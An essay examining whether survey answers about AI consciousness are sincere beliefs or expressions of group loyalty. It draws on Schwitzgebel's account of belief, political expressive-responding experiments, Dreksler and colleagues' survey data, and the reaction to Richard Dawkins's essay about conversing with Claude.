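Carol may neither quite believe nor quite disbelieve that her chatbot feels. In *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a typical believer would, both outwardly and inwardly. He calls this pattern a dispositional stereotype. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* gives conscious experience a central place in the pattern, so whether Carol believes her chatbot feels depends partly on what she feels when she closes the app, as well as on what she does.

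People can fit only part of the pattern of behavior and feeling that goes with a belief. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but tends to treat members of other races as less intelligent. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that this person believes in equality or that he doesn't. Carol could be in a similar position. She feels guilty after leaving her chatbot alone for a week, yet she cuts it off mid-sentence when the phone rings and never wonders what it does all day.

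This is different from being unsure. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots feel may act on that estimate all day, while Carol may be nearly certain at night and doubtful in the morning. An average of the two would not describe her at either time. Schwitzgebel suggests in *In Between* (2001) that accounts of belief based on probability cannot handle such cases. Critics reply that he has not ruled out an explanation in terms of degrees of belief, and Carol's credence may simply go up and down.

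Schwitzgebel admits that a deeper problem has nagged at him. We normally say that a belief *causes* behavior, but if a belief is just a pattern in how a person acts and reacts, it is not clear how it could. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) rejects this account and contrasts it with theories on which a belief is whatever inner feature produces the pattern. The dispute may not matter for a survey, because under either account a single number would hide how much Carol wavers.

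### Paid, alone and in daily life

The entries below apply each account to a woman whose answer favors her group, and assume that a researcher could somehow pay her for accuracy. Hannon discusses payment directly, but some of the other entries are inferences from what each philosopher says about belief.

| Account | Is the answer sincere? | With payment for accuracy | In private | When acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
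| Belief as signal (Funkhouser, Williams) | Yes | No change, since she would bet on what she believes | No change | Follows the belief, sometimes at a cost |
| Identity-protective belief (Kahan) | Yes | Little change if the belief is settled, more if she is reasoning on the spot | No change | Follows the belief, but seldom has much at stake |
| Religious credence (Van Leeuwen) | Sincere as a commitment, but not a report of fact | Changes if the money makes her treat the question as factual | Fades when nothing calls on her identity | Follows it in some settings only |
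| Badmouthing (Hannon) | No | Changes, unless refusing the money is another way to cheer | Drops the claim | Ignores the claim but supports her side |
| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | Yes, if she judges it true at the time | Could go either way | Varies | Fits the answer on some occasions and not others |

If Carol would bet on 95%, write it in her diary and plan her holidays around the chatbot, she believes it in every sense that matters here, even if the forum helped persuade her. If she is sure only when she is on the forum, her answer looks more like a religious credence. If she is torn even when she is alone, Schwitzgebel's account fits her best.

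Martin is harder to classify. If he raised his answer from 0% to 5% when offered money, he was probably exaggerating at first, though the money might also have made him think harder. If he stuck to 0%, he might sincerely believe it, or he might be refusing to trade his loyalty for money. Hannon points out that people who treat their loyalties as sacred may turn down money because taking it would taint them. In that case, giving up the prize would make Martin's insult more forceful.

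Ingrid would probably say 25% under all these conditions. She might support cheap precautions for AI systems without treating them as people. Only the origin of her view is in doubt. She may be a functionalist because the arguments convinced her, because everyone in her department was one, or both. A social origin would not make her arguments wrong, and a department that rewards good reasoning may lead its members toward the truth. Knowing what could change her mind would be more informative. Her belief still responds to evidence if she would revise it when a colleague found a flaw in functionalism, but probably doesn't if she would revise it only after her friends had revised theirs.

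### An explanation for every answer

Signaling may not explain any of these three answers, because an account that fits every possible answer gives us no reason to expect one over another. If Carol had said 50%, we could have said she was signaling humility. We could have read a 10% from Martin as a signal of fairness, and a refusal to answer as a signal of independence.

Every answer reveals something about the person who gives it. Smoke is evidence of fire but does not exist for that purpose, while a red traffic light exists only to signal drivers to stop. Funkhouser claims that some beliefs are like the traffic light. Martin's answer may reveal his politics, but his belief is a signal in this sense only if he holds it *because* of what it reveals.

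That can be tested in principle, because the belief should change when the group's position or the rewards change, even if the evidence stays the same. Cohen's experiment comes close, because he varied what people thought their party supported without changing the programs themselves. But it concerned approval of a policy, not belief in a fact. Participants might also have taken the party's support as a sign that the program fitted their values, although Hannon cites work by Gabriel Lenz that found little evidence for this explanation. Williams also sets out predictions meant to distinguish his hypothesis from other explanations of absurd beliefs. One natural test is whether Carol's claim becomes more attractive to her group as outsiders mock it more, since a simple wish to agree with friends would not have that effect.

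Proposed extensions make the theory harder to refute. In *Showing our seams*, Levy finds Funkhouser's case persuasive but too narrow, because it leaves out signals people send to themselves and signals that fall short of full belief. Both kinds of signal probably exist. But if Carol keeps her view when nobody is watching, a defender of the extended theory can say that she is signaling to herself, and if she drops it, that she never fully believed it.

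Van Leeuwen recognizes a similar weakness in his account. Asking people about a credence can make them feel that their identity is in question, which makes them profess the credence. He compares this to opening the refrigerator to check whether the light is always on. A survey on AI consciousness that starts with questions about AI companies might prompt Martin to profess his credence in the same way. Researchers can avoid this only by observing people who don't feel that anyone is testing their commitment.

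### Habit and caution

People's actions are also ambiguous evidence of what they believe. Martin may type "please" to a chatbot because he types it to everyone. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* gives the example of an elite athlete who describes her technique wrongly while performing it perfectly. Either she has a belief she cannot put into words, or something other than belief is guiding her.

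Schwitzgebel discusses an ancient version of the problem, in which a skeptic claims to suspend judgment about everything but still gets out of the way of a carriage. In a guest post on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, he suggests that the skeptic may step aside skillfully without judging that a carriage is coming. Carol could similarly comfort her chatbot fluently every evening without having decided that it feels anything.

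Caution can also lead people with very different beliefs to act the same way. Suppose that being polite to a chatbot takes one unit of effort, and insulting it would do 100 units of harm if it has feelings. Anyone who thinks there is more than a 1% chance that it has feelings should then be polite. Ingrid at 25%, Carol at 95% and a skeptic at 2% would all behave identically. An action shows roughly where someone's credence lies only if people with higher and lower credences would choose differently, so anyone designing such a test has to choose the effort and potential harm carefully.

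### What payment leaves in place

Even a perfect test of honesty would not remove a group's influence on what its members believe. Suppose Joan, the librarian, had a credence of 10% before she joined the campaign for AI welfare. After a year among campaigners, her credence is 30%, and she also likes to exaggerate a little for the cause. In the slider version of the cheering model, with an honesty weight of 0.5 and a taste for cheering of 0.2, she reports 50%. If a researcher paid her for accuracy, with I = 1.5, she would report 35%.

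Payment would remove 15 of the 40 points that the campaign added. Of the remaining 25, five would still be exaggeration and 20 would be sincere belief. If she had no desire to cheer, she would report 30% with or without payment, whether she had learned good arguments from the campaigners or wanted to fit in with them. The experiment would therefore not detect the campaign's influence.

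## Does an answer about AI consciousness express an identity?

The case that answers about AI consciousness express an identity still rests on an analogy, because Carol, Martin and Ingrid are invented and the experiments on expressive responding concern politics. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2026) suggests that some people who call a chatbot conscious may be doing what some Trump voters did with the inauguration photographs. They might be showing support for technology in general, or for other members of a forum for users of the companion app Replika, without treating the claim as true in their own thinking. Peters calls this "allegiance affirmation" and presents it as a possibility rather than a measured effect.

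For this to distort a survey answer, four things must be true of the same respondent:

1. Other people would recognize her answer as belonging to a group.
2. She gains something by showing that she belongs to it.
3. Her own credence differs from the group's answer.
4. The gain outweighs her wish to be honest, even in an anonymous survey.

If the third premise fails, her answer is sincere, however much her friends influenced it. The argument is therefore about misreporting, and it requires every premise to hold. If each premise held for half of the people who satisfied the ones before it, only about six respondents in a hundred would be misreporting out of loyalty. If those six believed 10% but said 80%, they would still raise the average by about four points.

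A gap between two groups' answers supports only the first premise. Groups that sincerely disagree produce gaps too.

### Two parties and no party line

Americans of both parties worry about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow", with concern in both parties. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that majorities across the political spectrum say the government has done too little about AI. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI is not a polarized issue, although the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to look after the public's interests.

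Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted the Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know.

Axios (2026) reports a Harris poll from May in which Republicans had warmed to AI more than Democrats had, perhaps partly because President Trump has embraced it. A much larger partisan gap appeared in March, when YouGov (2026) asked who should decide how the military uses AI tools. Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

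| Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| My opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year (Axios) | 35% | 44% |
| AI will harm my career opportunities and wages (Axios) | 40% | 32% |
| AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools (YouGov) | 64% | 24% |
| The military should be able to use AI tools any way it wants (YouGov) | 10% | 47% |

So party gaps over AI range from under ten points to forty, depending on whether the question touches an existing partisan dispute. A question's wording can easily provoke such a dispute, as in another YouGov poll that asked whether AI is smarter than Democrats and whether it is smarter than Republicans. Democrats were much more likely to say that AI is smarter than Republicans, and Republicans said the same about Democrats. Respondents also disparaged the other party's intelligence more than they praised their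 own party's. Presumably few of them were answering from an actual comparison between AI and either party's members.

None of these questions concerns consciousness, which pollsters who report results by party rarely ask about. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) comes close to the subject, but its question groups robots with animals and nature, so someone who believes only that animals have feelings should also agree.

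It is also hard to say what the party answer would be. Both admirers and critics of AI have reasons to favor either a high or a low probability:

| | A high probability could mean | A low probability could mean |
|---|---|---|
| From an admirer of AI | The technology is so good that it has a mind | It is a tool, so nobody should restrict it for its own sake |
| From a critic of AI | Companies may be creating beings that suffer | The companies are selling hype |

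Commentators on both the left and the right deny that AI is conscious. The left-leaning site Talking Points Memo does so in the title of *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* The conservative columnist Daniel McCarthy argues in *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* that nobody can be cruel to a computer program, any more than to a toaster. It would therefore be hard to guess how a respondent votes from an answer of "0%" alone.

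### A weak test of left and right

Dreksler and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether political identity is related to beliefs about AI experience. Their public sample had quotas for political affiliation, and they asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and to rate their religiosity from 1 to 7. In a supplementary analysis, none of politics, religiosity, age, gender or use of AI significantly predicted the year in which people thought the chance of an AI system with subjective experience would reach 50%.

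People's politics did predict how they thought such a system should be treated. Members of the public further to the right were less likely to want it to have legal protection from harm, personal care, or "computing rights" such as maintenance and access to energy. In both the public and researcher samples, people further to the right were also less supportive of protecting its welfare.

This test is too weak to show that politics affects what people want for AI systems but not what they believe about them. Some respondents named years many centuries away, and among members of the public who gave a year for a 50% chance, the standard deviation was 463 years. If forecasts varied that much across the whole public sample, and political views were spread evenly along the scale, people at the two ends would have had to differ by about a century for the result to be statistically significant. The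 test would probably have missed a gap of ten or twenty years. The questions about treatment used five-point scales, which don't allow answers as extreme as the year 5000, so smaller differences could show up.

The analysis also covered only a future date, so it did not relate politics to the probability that conscious AI existed in 2024, the answer that matters most for how people treat current systems. Dreksler and colleagues describe these regressions as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. This makes chance findings more likely and is a reason for caution about the results on treatment.

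Even a clear party gap could have several explanations other than identity signaling. Religious people lean Republican and might doubt that a machine could have a soul. Supporters of one party might use chatbots more, or read different newspapers. The largest published gap on machine consciousness is between the Arabic-speaking and southern European participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey. That gap has nothing to do with American parties and may partly come from how people in different places understood the survey's statement.

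### What friends think

People may want to agree with those close to them as well as with their party. According to Gault, almost 70% of AIMS respondents in 2026 agreed that "most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings". If people want to please those close to them, most have a reason to deny that AI is conscious, which would lower the share who say that sentient AI exists.

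That share has stayed close to 17%, and many more people are not sure. In the national sample of late 2024, 55% either said that sentient AIs exist or were not sure. If those proportions still held in 2026 and everyone answered both questions, this 55% must overlap with the 70% who said that people close to them rule out feelings in AI, and the overlap must include at least 25% of all respondents. Those respondents evidently felt free to differ from their friends on a survey.

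This doesn't show that everyone felt free. Some of those who answered "no" may have had private doubts. People also tend to assume that their friends agree with them, so part of the 70% could come from respondents projecting their own opinions onto their friends. And the question covers only what friends think, not whether they would mind a different opinion. Friends can disagree without harming the friendship, as most people's friends do about films.

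Denying that chatbots are conscious is also too common to reveal much about a person. On Williams's account, beliefs signal allegiance best when outsiders reject them, and here the belief that outsiders reject is that chatbots feel. Communities of companion-chatbot users are therefore the most plausible place to look for such signaling among the public. A member of a Replika forum who announces that her companion is conscious shows that she takes the other members' relationships seriously. Calling it a text predictor might upset people whose company she values.

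She also has a personal reason to believe it. Peters cites Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, who studied people's interactions with Replika and found that those who rated the chatbots as more conscious and humanlike viewed the technology more positively. It is surely easier to feel understood by something one thinks can understand. A forum member may therefore report a high probability because she has talked with a convincing chatbot every evening, because believing it is conscious comforts her, or because she wants to support her friends. Any of these reasons would make her answer differ from a non-user's, but only the third would require her to misreport her belief.

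Broader comparisons between users and non-users give mixed results. Colombatto and Fleming found that frequent users of ChatGPT rated it as more conscious. In their public sample, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant link between generative AI use and forecasts, but frequent users were more likely to want legal protection, respect and care for AI systems with subjective experience. Neither result is about companionship, because a measure of how often people use generative AI puts Carol in the same category as an accountant who uses ChatGPT all day to fix spreadsheets.

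Someone who posts on the forum under a familiar name can expect thanks from other members. They will never see her answer to an anonymous survey, so there she gains at most the private satisfaction of taking their side. The political experiments suggest that this satisfaction can be enough to influence some people's answers.

### When a school of thought predicts the number

Experts' answers are easier to link to groups. A philosopher who gives a high probability is unlikely to think that consciousness requires a living body, and her colleagues can probably guess which theories she favors. *AI and Consciousness* lists prominent thinkers who consider conscious AI a distant prospect at best. Seth, Block and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who emphasize biology, are on the list, but so are the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

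These groups would disagree even if nobody cared about belonging to them. Chandaria and colleagues say the dispute is mainly about the level of description at which consciousness arises. Suppose two researchers agree that today's language models have a 20% chance of being conscious if the right kind of computation is enough, and no chance otherwise. One is 80% confident that computation is enough, and the other is 10% confident. If both are honest and consistent, the first will say 16% and the second 2%, a gap that follows from their theories.

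A researcher may still have joined her school of thought for social reasons, and loyalty may keep her there. But she would then believe its theory, and the probability that follows from it would be her credence. The third premise requires the odder case of someone stating a number she doesn't believe. For example, a defender of the biological view might privately think machines have a 15% chance of being conscious but write 1% out of loyalty to others who hold that view. This could happen, especially among people who have built careers on one position, but no survey has yet shown how often it does.

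Among the AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, use of generative AI was the only background characteristic that significantly predicted their forecasts.

| Researcher's use of generative AI | Median year for a 50% chance | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Tried once or twice, not now | 2088 | 27 |
| Every few months | 2055 | 19 |
| About monthly | 2050 | 44 |
| About weekly | 2050 | 93 |
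| About daily | 2048 | 92 |
| More than once a day | 2043 | 151 |

Heavy users might be showing enthusiasm for the technology. They might equally have seen more of what it can do, or use it more because they expect faster progress in AI generally. The striking 2088 figure comes from only 27 people.

### A speech and a form

In public, AI companies appear to fall into rival camps on AI consciousness. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted on Twitter that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". Anthropic published the page *Exploring model welfare* in April 2025 and has begun assessing whether its models might have interests. That August Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published the essay *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*. Dreksler and colleagues quote him calling research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly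 dangerous".

All three had audiences. Peters argues that a developer can profit from suggesting its system has feelings, since users may become more attached to it. Replika's owners market it as an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient. Peters adds that a company such as Anthropic that shows concern for AI welfare may look ethically prepared to customers, policymakers and investors. A company that wants businesses to treat its models as ordinary software has the opposite incentive. These incentives make the second premise plausible for employees who speak in public. They don't show that anyone at Anthropic or Microsoft is insincere, because people also tend to join or found organizations that share their views.

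Public positions are a poor guide to credences. Suleyman's remark is about a field of research, and someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that current models are conscious could agree with it because they fear the research will encourage users' delusions. Another person with the same credence could support Anthropic's program because it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. The phrase "may be slightly conscious" is as compatible with a credence of 5% as with one of 60%.

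The researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed had little reason to answer for show. Before starting, they read that their data would be confidential, and the $50 voucher didn't depend on their answers. The invitation didn't reveal the topic, so an organized effort by one camp is unlikely, and the 6.2% response rate isn't a sign that campaigners on either side were especially likely to respond. Respondents could still have grandstanded once they saw the question.

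The answers contain some evidence about conformity. Dreksler and colleagues also asked researchers to guess what a typical fellow researcher would say. Those who gave probabilities had a median of 25% for AI consciousness by 2034, but their median guess for their colleagues was 50%. A researcher at 25% who wanted to blend in should have given a higher answer. However, the guess of 50% may just mean "no idea", and people who don't know what their group thinks can't match it. Researchers who named years gave 2050 as the year when the probability reaches 50%, and correctly guessed that their colleagues would too. They could have been answering honestly or copying the answer they expected from others.

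The researchers also estimated the probability that an AI system able to feel pain and suffer existed in 2024. The median was zero, and three quarters of those who answered gave 2.75% or less. A researcher who wanted to help the cause of AI welfare would have good reason to exaggerate this probability, since suffering makes the strongest case for protection, but such exaggeration was evidently rare in this group. It is harder to tell whether some of the zeros expressed contempt for the idea, because a person who sincerely finds it absurd would give the same answer.

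### Dawkins and Claudia

Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist and skeptic who wrote *The God Delusion*, spent a few days talking to Anthropic's Claude in the spring of 2026. His essay about it, *When Dawkins met Claude* (2026), appeared on UnHerd on May 2. According to Sorbonne Université's teaching slides, *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, Claude wrote sonnets about the Forth Bridge and analyzed Dawkins's unpublished novel. When he asked what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it didn't know whether it was like anything. He told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are."

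The argument in the slides has two steps. First, a rich enough conversation, of the kind Alan Turing proposed as a test of machine thought, counts against denying consciousness. Second, Claude can hold such a conversation. Dawkins therefore asks, if these machines are not conscious, what more would it take? An opponent can reject the first step because developers train models on human conversation, so one would expect them to imitate it well whether or not they are conscious.

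Many people who might have sided with Dawkins were dismayed. Seth (2026), in *Richard Dawkins’ chatbot isn’t conscious*, dismissed the chatbot as "just all talk". *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), on the skeptical blog NeuroLogica, complained that he had strayed outside his expertise without properly consulting experts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the episode the "Claude Delusion", as Ingram recounts in *Has Richard Dawkins lost his mind or has AI gained one?*. Mishra (2026), an admirer whose thinking Dawkins had shaped, found it "a little heartbreaking" in *Look What You Made Me Do*. The Church Times thought the essay might be the most embarrassing thing he had ever written. Mindplex's *Richard Dawkins reflects on AI consciousness* (2026) offered some support, agreeing that talking to these systems feels like talking to intelligent people.

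The scorn Dawkins received for his essay is decent evidence that he wasn't trying to show loyalty to skeptics, and it makes sincerity more likely. But it isn't conclusive, because he belongs to more than one group. He has spent his career arguing that minds came from blind physical processes, and someone who regards the brain as a biological machine has a natural reason to allow that another machine might be conscious. To fellow materialists, the essay could look like a brave application of principles they share. A public contrarian can also enjoy defying his own side. Dawkins had also grown fond of the chatbot, which he renamed Claudia and expected to die when he deleted the conversation. That attachment could have biased his judgment without making him less sincere.

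It is also unclear what Dawkins believes. Ingram reports that he concluded Claude is conscious, Mishra reports that he concluded it "might well be", and Rationale Magazine's *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?* (2026) points out that he did not express certainty. His statement "You bloody well are" suggests a probability above 90%. His question about what more it would take seems to be a challenge to opponents, and someone who put the probability at 40% could also ask it. A survey would at least have required him to give a number.

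The case is better evidence about the second premise than about the third. People who make claims about AI consciousness under their own names face rewards and penalties, and a younger scientist who watched the reaction to Dawkins's essay might keep a similar opinion to herself. But we can't infer from the essay what she would enter in an anonymous survey. Fear of ridicule can also lower the probability a person states, even if they have no loyalty to a group.

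### Before the camps form

Several writers expect the divisions to deepen. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* predicts a period of confusion and sharp disagreement. Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute told Gault to expect a growing divide between people who care for AI and want to "coevolve" with it and people who flatly oppose it. He sees people with AI friends or romantic partners as an early sign of this. But *On Birch's “AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto”*, a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, observes that political framings of the subject have not yet become established, and that early choices could influence which ones do.

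In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Google DeepMind researchers Bales and Gabriel (2026) consider how a society could live with disagreement about AI consciousness. They imagine that some people will form emotional bonds with AI systems and come to see them as conscious, while others find the idea absurd. They want continuing public deliberation, through which people might discover or build an "overlapping consensus", agreeing on policies while still disagreeing about consciousness. Where that fails, people might find compromises that give every side something. Bales and Gabriel concede that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and think it needs mutual respect and "democratic hope".

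People who disagree about the probability of AI consciousness may already agree on some of what developers should do. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 85% of the public and 68% of AI researchers agreed that developers should implement safeguards now, although members of both groups gave widely different probabilities. The question did not specify whom the safeguards should protect, so some respondents may have been thinking of humans and others of machines, and this kind of agreement can survive because it leaves that unspecified.

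Bales and Gabriel describe a disagreement between sincere people. If many answers were expressions of loyalty, mutual respect would have to start from something else, since an argument about theories of consciousness would not persuade someone who was using the topic to attack an industry. Treating sincere opponents as if they were signaling would also do harm, because Carol would hardly feel respected if Martin told her she didn't believe what she was saying.

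### How far each premise holds

Among the US public, an answer about AI consciousness seems unlikely to express a party identity. Worry about AI crosses party lines, commentators from both sides deny that AI is conscious, and either answer could come from an admirer or a critic of AI. It is more plausible that answers express membership in companion-chatbot communities, but these are small compared with a national sample. Among experts, there is a strong case that answers express allegiance to a school of thought. The case is less certain for allegiance to an employer, because Dreksler and colleagues sampled authors from leading AI venues and did not compare the staff of rival companies.

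Executives, campaigners and well-known scientists can gain or lose by what they say in public about AI consciousness, so the second premise holds for them. Ordinary respondents have less to gain. Most Americans say that people close to them rule out feelings in AI, so if social reward affects their answers at all, it probably favors denial.

There is almost no evidence for the third premise. Researchers have recorded what groups say, and in some cases what people think others would say, but they haven't documented anyone whose actual credence differs from the one they reported. Experts disagree roughly as we would expect from the theories they hold. Differences between users and non-users could come from experience or attachment. The premise is the weakest part of the argument, and larger differences between groups wouldn't strengthen it.

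There are reasons both to accept and to doubt the fourth premise. Misreporting is easier about machine consciousness than about unemployment, because nobody can prove a respondent wrong and few people have a settled number in mind, so a small exaggeration probably feels almost honest. But the motive to misreport is probably weaker too. In Graham's collection, discouraging expressive responding removed about a quarter of the party gap on questions chosen because supporters of two old and hostile parties were likely to disagree. Most people don't yet belong to opposing groups on AI consciousness. An AI researcher with a public position to defend is more likely to misreport than a member of the public, but she too can answer a survey without her colleagues seeing her response.

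## Substituted questions, guesses, pretence and noise

Two groups with the same beliefs about AI consciousness can give different answers, and the gap can look like identity signaling even if nobody is signaling. This can happen when some people answer a question the survey didn't ask. Others have no opinion and guess, mean something different by "conscious", or are talking about a fictional character. A few click without reading.

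### Answering another question

A diner who enjoyed her meal but not the slow service may rate the food badly because the restaurant's survey asks only about food. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker call this response substitution, using the question asked to answer a different one. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes three experiments that Gal and Rucker published in 2011. In the first, volunteers read about Anne, who bought a $250 fondue set for one dinner party and never used it again. The volunteers thought she was wasteful, and those who rated her intelligence first rated it lower than those who had already rated her wastefulness.

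In the second experiment, volunteers rated a snack bar from either a moral or an immoral company. Those who had no space for comments used the quality rating to express their opinion of the company. In the third, volunteers imagined excellent food and service at a restaurant and then rated only its décor. Those who thought their rating could convey their opinion of the restaurant rated the décor lower if they knew they could comment later.

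People asked about machine consciousness could easily answer a different question instead. Someone who finds chatbots astonishing, is fond of one, or thinks AI systems deserve rights may express that with a high number if the survey offers no other place for it. Someone who thinks chatbots are overrated may enter 0%. People could give either answer for these reasons without belonging to a group.

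People can distinguish whether AI is intelligent from whether it has subjective experience when they see both questions together. Early in their survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked when AI would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities. Among the public, 59% said that AI already had intelligence, but only 18% said it had subjective experience and 5% said it had emotions. However, the list let people who admire AI express their admiration by crediting it with other capacities, such as intelligence. If the survey had asked only about subjective experience, some of them might have answered yes to express that admiration.

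The closest political parallel is a question about beauty, because its answers can't be checked either. An earlier study found that partisans rated a person as more or less attractive depending on how that person voted. In *How Robust Is Evidence of Partisan Perceptual Bias in Survey Responses?*, Yair and Huber (2021) repeated the study with two changes. Some respondents could first say whether the person had good values, which the researchers call "blowing off steam". Others were told in advance that they would be asked about the person's values. Preliminary results in Huber and Gerber's slides show the partisan gap in beauty ratings falling by 48%.

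*Less Partisan but No More Competent* (Graham and Yair, 2025) applied the idea to telling facts from opinions. It reports two experiments in the United States and two in Israel, with 10,614 respondents in total. A control group only sorted statements into factual claims, such as "The Earth is warmer today than it was 100 years ago", and opinions, such as "Abortions should be legal in most cases". Other respondents first said whether they agreed with each statement or thought it was accurate. This narrowed the gap between political opponents in all four experiments, significantly so in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding had made the gap 50–60% larger in the United States and about 30% larger in Israel.

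Respondents did not get better at the task, however, because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A Republican may know that the statement about the Earth's temperature is a factual claim but call it an opinion because he disagrees with it. Once he has said that he disagrees, he can classify it correctly. A Democrat who has no idea how to classify the statement may call it a fact because she agrees with it. Once she has said that she agrees, she has to guess, and she may guess wrong. Graham and Yair call the first case hidden knowledge and the second hidden ignorance. Such ignorance is common. The University of Illinois (2024) reports a survey in which 45.7% of Americans did no better than a coin flip at a similar task.

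People can also use questions about changes of mind to express views they already held. Graham and Coppock (2021) discuss a poll of 575 Alabama voters about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate facing allegations of sexual misconduct. When pollsters asked how the allegations had affected their support, 29% said they were now more likely to support him. Many of them had probably supported him all along and wanted to say so. Similarly, people who already believed in AI consciousness may tell surveyors that using chatbots has made them more inclined to believe in it.

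Letting people answer the other question first reduced partisan bias by only about two points on average in Graham's collection of experiments. It can also backfire, since someone who has just praised a politician may find it harder to criticize him. Yair and Schaffner (2022), in *Response Decoupling and Partisans' Evaluations of Politicians' Transgressions*, therefore tried a different first question. They told Israelis that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had hosted his son at a Passover dinner despite pandemic restrictions, and first asked some of them whether this had any bearing on how well he was handling the pandemic. Respondents could then condemn the dinner without condemning his record. The technique had a small effect in Israel and no significant effect in two American studies with 3,172 respondents, so either most of the disagreement was sincere or the technique was too weak.

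Response substitution and misreporting overlap. A person who would rather answer "Whose side are you on?" may be doing both. Researchers can tell them apart by varying the question that comes first. If people give lower probabilities of AI consciousness after rating how impressive chatbots are, some of them had been using the probability to express admiration. A campaigner who misreports to raise the published average should exaggerate just as much after that question, because only the probability helps her cause.

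Dreksler and colleagues' survey could be used for such a test. They randomized the order of its four main parts, so about half the respondents should have answered questions on the moral treatment of AI before giving their forecasts. Comparing the two halves would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret, because questions about moral treatment may also remind people of reasons to think that AI has experiences. Telling people that a question is coming, as Yair and Huber did, reduces that problem because nobody has to think through an answer first.

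### No opinion, but a number anyway

Converse's term for having no opinion but answering anyway is a "non-attitude". On the strictest version of his theory, everyone either has a fixed opinion or picks at random, and we can estimate how many people do each. In the 1980 interviews that Zaller and Feldman (1992) discuss, about half of respondents gave the same answer six months apart, and about 30% would have done so by chance. If a share *s* of people have fixed opinions, the share giving the same answer twice is

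s + 0.3(1 − s).

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives s = 0.29, so fewer than a third of the respondents would have had an opinion at all. Under Zaller and Feldman's own theory, more of them could have had real feelings about the question, since people with mixed feelings also waver.

A person with no opinion on AI consciousness can enter 50% on a probability scale, and the survey will record this as a belief that AI consciousness is as likely as not. Suppose everyone with an opinion puts the probability at 5%, while 10% of researchers and 30% of the public have no opinion and enter 50%. The mean will be 9.5% for researchers and 18.5% for the public, a nine-point gap even though everyone with an opinion gave the same answer. Both medians will still be 5%.

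Random guessing pulls both groups toward the same average, which makes a real gap smaller. Guesses widen a gap when people base them on their loyalties. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2023) reports a 2017 survey that asked workers on Mechanical Turk nine politically charged factual questions, including where Barack Obama was born. One version followed the style of commercial polls, with no "don't know" option and with sentences such as "some people believe Barack Obama was not born in the United States". The other versions removed some or all of these features.

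| Version of the questions | Advantage when the correct answer suits one's party |
|---|---|
| Commercial style | 35 points |
| Without "some people believe" | 38 points |
| "Don't know" offered, respondents told it is fine not to know | 21 points |
| "Don't know" offered, no wording that encourages guessing | 22 points |

The gap shrank by about 40% in the versions that let people answer "don't know". Some people who chose that option may have been cheerleaders avoiding the question, so guessing may not explain the whole reduction. Shen and colleagues also found that partisan gaps were up to 50% smaller when they counted a correct answer as knowledge only if the respondent was confident of it.

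Researchers can check for guessing by asking the same people again a few weeks later. Someone who guessed will often give a different number, but someone who exaggerated out of loyalty has the same reason to do it again. Graham and Yair (2023) got stable answers from confident believers in the stolen-election claim, which makes guessing unlikely but doesn't rule out misreporting.

Retesting also misses people who say 50% both times because they have no idea. Asking how confident they are should identify them, since people who are guessing usually know it. But the typical answer in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, "somewhat confident", was also the midpoint of the scale, so some respondents may have chosen it because they had no idea how confident they were.

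### What people mean by "conscious"

People who agree about what today's AI systems can do may still disagree about whether to call them conscious. Before defining subjective experience in detail, Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents which of the eight capacities consciousness requires. The table combines their answers with the forecasts for six of the capacities. "Has it now" means AI more likely than not had the capacity in 2024.

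| Capacity | Required: researchers | Required: public | Has it now: researchers | Has it now: public | Never will: researchers | Never will: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 79% | 88% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 31% |
| Perception and awareness | 65% | 87% | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
| Subjective experience | 53% | 51% | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Intelligence | 52% | 53% | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
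| Emotions | 36% | 61% | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |
| Pleasure or pain | 32% | 53% | 11% | 6% | 21% | 47% |

Only about half of each group thought that consciousness requires subjective experience, though many philosophers would say that "consciousness" means subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that respondents may use the word differently from philosophers, that the short description of subjective experience may have been unclear, or that some people may not have thought about it for long. The description, "Capable of having experiences that feel like something from a single point of view", is hard to grasp on a first reading.

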